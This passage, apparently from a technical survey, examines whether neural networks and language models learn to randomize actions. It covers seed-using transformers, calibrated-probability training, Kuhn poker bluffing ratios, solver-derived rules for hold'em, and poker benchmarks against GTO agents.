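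Generic training can also produce very strong play without any check on how often the policy chooses each action. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a network rewarded only for winning a strategy game with hidden information. The network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A moving average of its weights consistently played better than the latest weights. This fits the idea that an average lies closer to equilibrium than the individual strategies self-play cycles through, although averaging weights is not the same as averaging strategies.

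### When a network learns to use a seed

DeepNash's program always sampled from its output. In *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers*, von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) instead gave small transformers, the type of network used in language models, a seed of random bits as an extra input. The networks could ignore the seed, so the researchers could study whether they would learn to randomize.

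In one task, a network read up to 20 items, could store only some of them, and then had to recall one. If it always stores the same items, an adversary can ask about one of the others. A simpler version with two items and room for one shows how the training objective matters. The researchers' loss function is

(average over inputs of (expected loss on the input)^q)^(1/q)

where the expected loss is an average over seeds. When q is 1, this is the ordinary average loss. As q grows, it approaches the loss on the worst input.

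| | Loss on item A | Loss on item B | q = 1 | q = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always store A | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Store A or B at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At q = 1 the two policies tie, so training does not favor the random one. More generally, some fixed seed always does at least as well on average as a random seed. With q = 1 the networks ignored the seed, and they could answer each question either with every seed or with none. In the recall task, their answers began to vary clearly with the seed at a q of about 16. Any q above 1 favors randomizing in this simplified example, so the networks probably needed a higher q because the random policy was hard to learn.

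Another task was to color ten points on a ring with three colors so that no neighbors matched, with each point able to exchange information only with its neighbors. Networks trained with larger values of q used the seed and did much better on difficult rings. A network with a fixed seed that sampled its colors at the output did not do as well, possibly because output sampling draws each color separately, whereas a seed can coordinate choices across points. The courier who had to take the same road twice similarly needed a shared draw.

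### Training language models to mix

Only an opponent that adapts can act as the adversary in this loss function. One experiment in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) tuned a language model to play matching pennies against another whose weights stayed fixed. If the fixed model favors heads even slightly, the most profitable policy is to choose the same side every time, so higher earnings would not show that the tuned model had learned to randomize. The paper reports that tuned models reached pure equilibria more often in other games.

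Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent changes with the model, but researchers often use it for goals other than equilibrium play. *SPIRAL* (2025), for example, uses zero-sum games between language models to improve their reasoning. A gain in reasoning or win rate doesn't show how often the model takes each action in a given situation.

A more direct approach is to train the model on the desired distribution. The usual training loss for language models, cross-entropy, rewards accurate probabilities. For a 30-70 choice, it is

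−0.3 ln p − 0.7 ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability the model gives the first option. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when p is exactly 0.3. A model that gives the likelier option 99 percent has a loss of 1.39, whereas in a game with two equally profitable actions it would lose no reward at all.

Baldelli and colleagues trained models on stated distributions in two ways. In *hard-target* training, they drew many numbers from the distribution and had the model imitate them. In *soft-target* training, they converted the target probabilities of complete numbers into a probability for each next token and trained the model on those probabilities. Kuhn's rule converts the weights of complete plans in much the same way.

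Both methods worked, and the improvement carried over to requests in natural language. The researchers measured the output distributions directly, so this is better evidence of learned randomization than a game score would be. But the training only teaches the model to randomize according to probabilities it is given. To play a game this way, the model would still need a person or program to work out the right probabilities.

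### Linked frequencies in poker

Programs called *solvers* can do that for poker. They compute approximate equilibria, which poker players call *game-theory-optimal* (GTO) strategies. Poker is a harder test than matching pennies because the right probability at one decision depends on the player's choices at others.

Kuhn, who proved the theorem, also devised Kuhn poker, a game small enough to show this. Each of two players puts in one chip and receives one card from a three-card deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player can bet another chip or pass, and a player who faces a bet can call or fold. Suppose a player holding the queen faces a bet. Calling wins three chips if the bettor has the jack and loses one if the bettor has the king. The player is therefore indifferent between calling and folding if the bettor has the jack one quarter of the time.

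The first player achieves this by betting the jack one third as often as the king. If it always bets the king, it should bluff with the jack a third of the time, and if it bets the king only half the time, it should bluff one time in six. The correct bluffing rate therefore depends on how often the player would bet a card it doesn't hold. Each prompt shows a language model only one card, so its betting probabilities have to keep this ratio across separate prompts. In full Texas hold'em, a player can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards.

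A general instruction to mix actions leaves this calculation to the model. *EpiAgent* (2026), which covers self-play between language-model agents, includes a Kuhn poker prompt with a "Balanced (GTO)" style among several others. Under this style, the model should bluff and call at sound frequencies, but the description gives no numbers.

### Turning solver frequencies into rules

In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) tried to help language models find the right frequencies in two-player hold'em hands. They collected over 250 million decisions from a commercial solver and trained a decision tree to reproduce the solver's probabilities.

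Each endpoint of the tree names a single action, and the mixture comes from the probability of reaching each endpoint. For example, if a hand reaches "call" endpoints with total probability 0.6 and "raise" endpoints with total probability 0.4, the resulting action is a call 60 percent of the time. A language model whose reasoning always determines its action mixes in the same way, because the probability of each action is the total probability of the lines of reasoning that lead to it.

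To write a rule for a particular hand, the researchers found another hand that the solver plays differently in the same situation and described the features that separate the two. In one case, the player held a ten and a nine with an eight, a six and a five on the table, and faced a raise. Asked directly, a language model put most of the probability on folding. The solver never folds there and mixes calling with raising, partly because a seven would complete a very strong straight. After seeing a rule that contrasted the hand with a weaker one, GPT-5.5 shifted toward the solver's mixture.

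The main test covered eight configurations of Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models. The error is the average difference between the model's stated probability for an action and the solver's.

| What the prompt added | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the situation and the hand | 0.211 |
| Numerical summaries of the situation | 0.256 |
| The hand's route through the tree | 0.173 |
| A rule contrasting it with another hand | 0.100 |

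With two possible actions, this error equals the total variation distance. With three, an error of 0.100 means a distance of 0.15. The rules also raised the model's rate of agreement with the solver on the most likely action from 57.2 to 76.1 percent. They did more than correct the top choice, because even in cases where the model got the top action right under every prompt the researchers compared, the rules reduced the error by 38.8 percent relative to showing the route alone.

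The numerical summaries made the predictions worse, so extra information alone did not help. The models could not succeed by copying a displayed hand, because its solver probabilities had to differ from the target's by an average of at least 0.20 per action. But the researchers chose the comparison using the solver's answer for the target hand, so the choice may have revealed some information about that answer. The results therefore do not show how well the method would work for an unsolved hand.

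The researchers tested only selection, by comparing the probabilities the models wrote down with the solver's. Yang and Zhang's experiments showed that a model can state a correct mixture and then choose the same action nearly every time. A program that sampled from the stated probabilities would solve this problem but would not correct the remaining errors in the probabilities.

Wang and colleagues measured exploitability for the trees in two endgames small enough to solve exactly. A tree restricted to five features at each branch could be exploited for about 0.35 percent of the starting pot, and a less restricted tree for about 0.14 percent. These results do not apply to the language models, which could consistently err in one direction, such as by folding too often.

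### Frequencies and winnings

Most poker agents are judged by how much they win. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave language models detailed rules from human experts and had them play against GTO Wizard, a strong solver-based agent. The table shows losses per hand in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets).

| | Default prompt | With expert rules |
|---|---|---|
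| GPT-5.5 | 132 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 | 87 |

This is a large improvement, even though the margins of error range from 21 to 64. But it is weak evidence about mixing, because a Kuhn poker player who never bluffs with the jack loses nothing against an opponent that keeps to an equilibrium strategy. The player wins less with the king only once the opponent notices and folds every queen to a bet.

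A language model that always chose the solver's most likely action could therefore nearly break even against GTO Wizard, though an adaptive opponent could easily exploit it. The models' losses must come mostly from actions that are rare or absent in the equilibrium strategy. Some losses reflect more basic errors. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours but described its cards as a king and a queen with no pair.

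The expert rules in *PokerSkill* include a table for each of 12 situations before the shared cards appear, listing how often to take each action with various hands. The model still makes the final choice, so if a table calls for a raise 30 percent of the time, the model faces the same task as when a prompt states the odds. To find out whether the model follows the table, researchers would have to repeat the same decision many times and count the actions.

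In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model directly to play better. They had it imitate about 5,000 solver actions accompanied by written reasoning, then rewarded its individual actions according to a solver's estimates of regret. The model's reasoning improved, but its play remained too inaccurate to compete with traditional methods.

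Neither stage was well suited to teaching the model how often to take each action. Even if all 5,000 examples had come from Leduc hold'em, they would have averaged about five for each of its 936 information sets, too few to distinguish bluffing 20 percent of the time from bluffing 40 percent of the time. A reward for individual actions also favors whichever action scores highest, so it can't by itself teach a particular mixture. The researchers then trained the model to call an external solver for its actions, which improved its results but moved the choice of strategy outside the model.

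An agent can win more by moving away from equilibrium. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that learns to exploit weak play, trained against opponents that follow fixed strategies. In Kuhn poker, one of these opponents never bets and folds to every bet. The most profitable response is to bet with every card, which wins one chip a hand.
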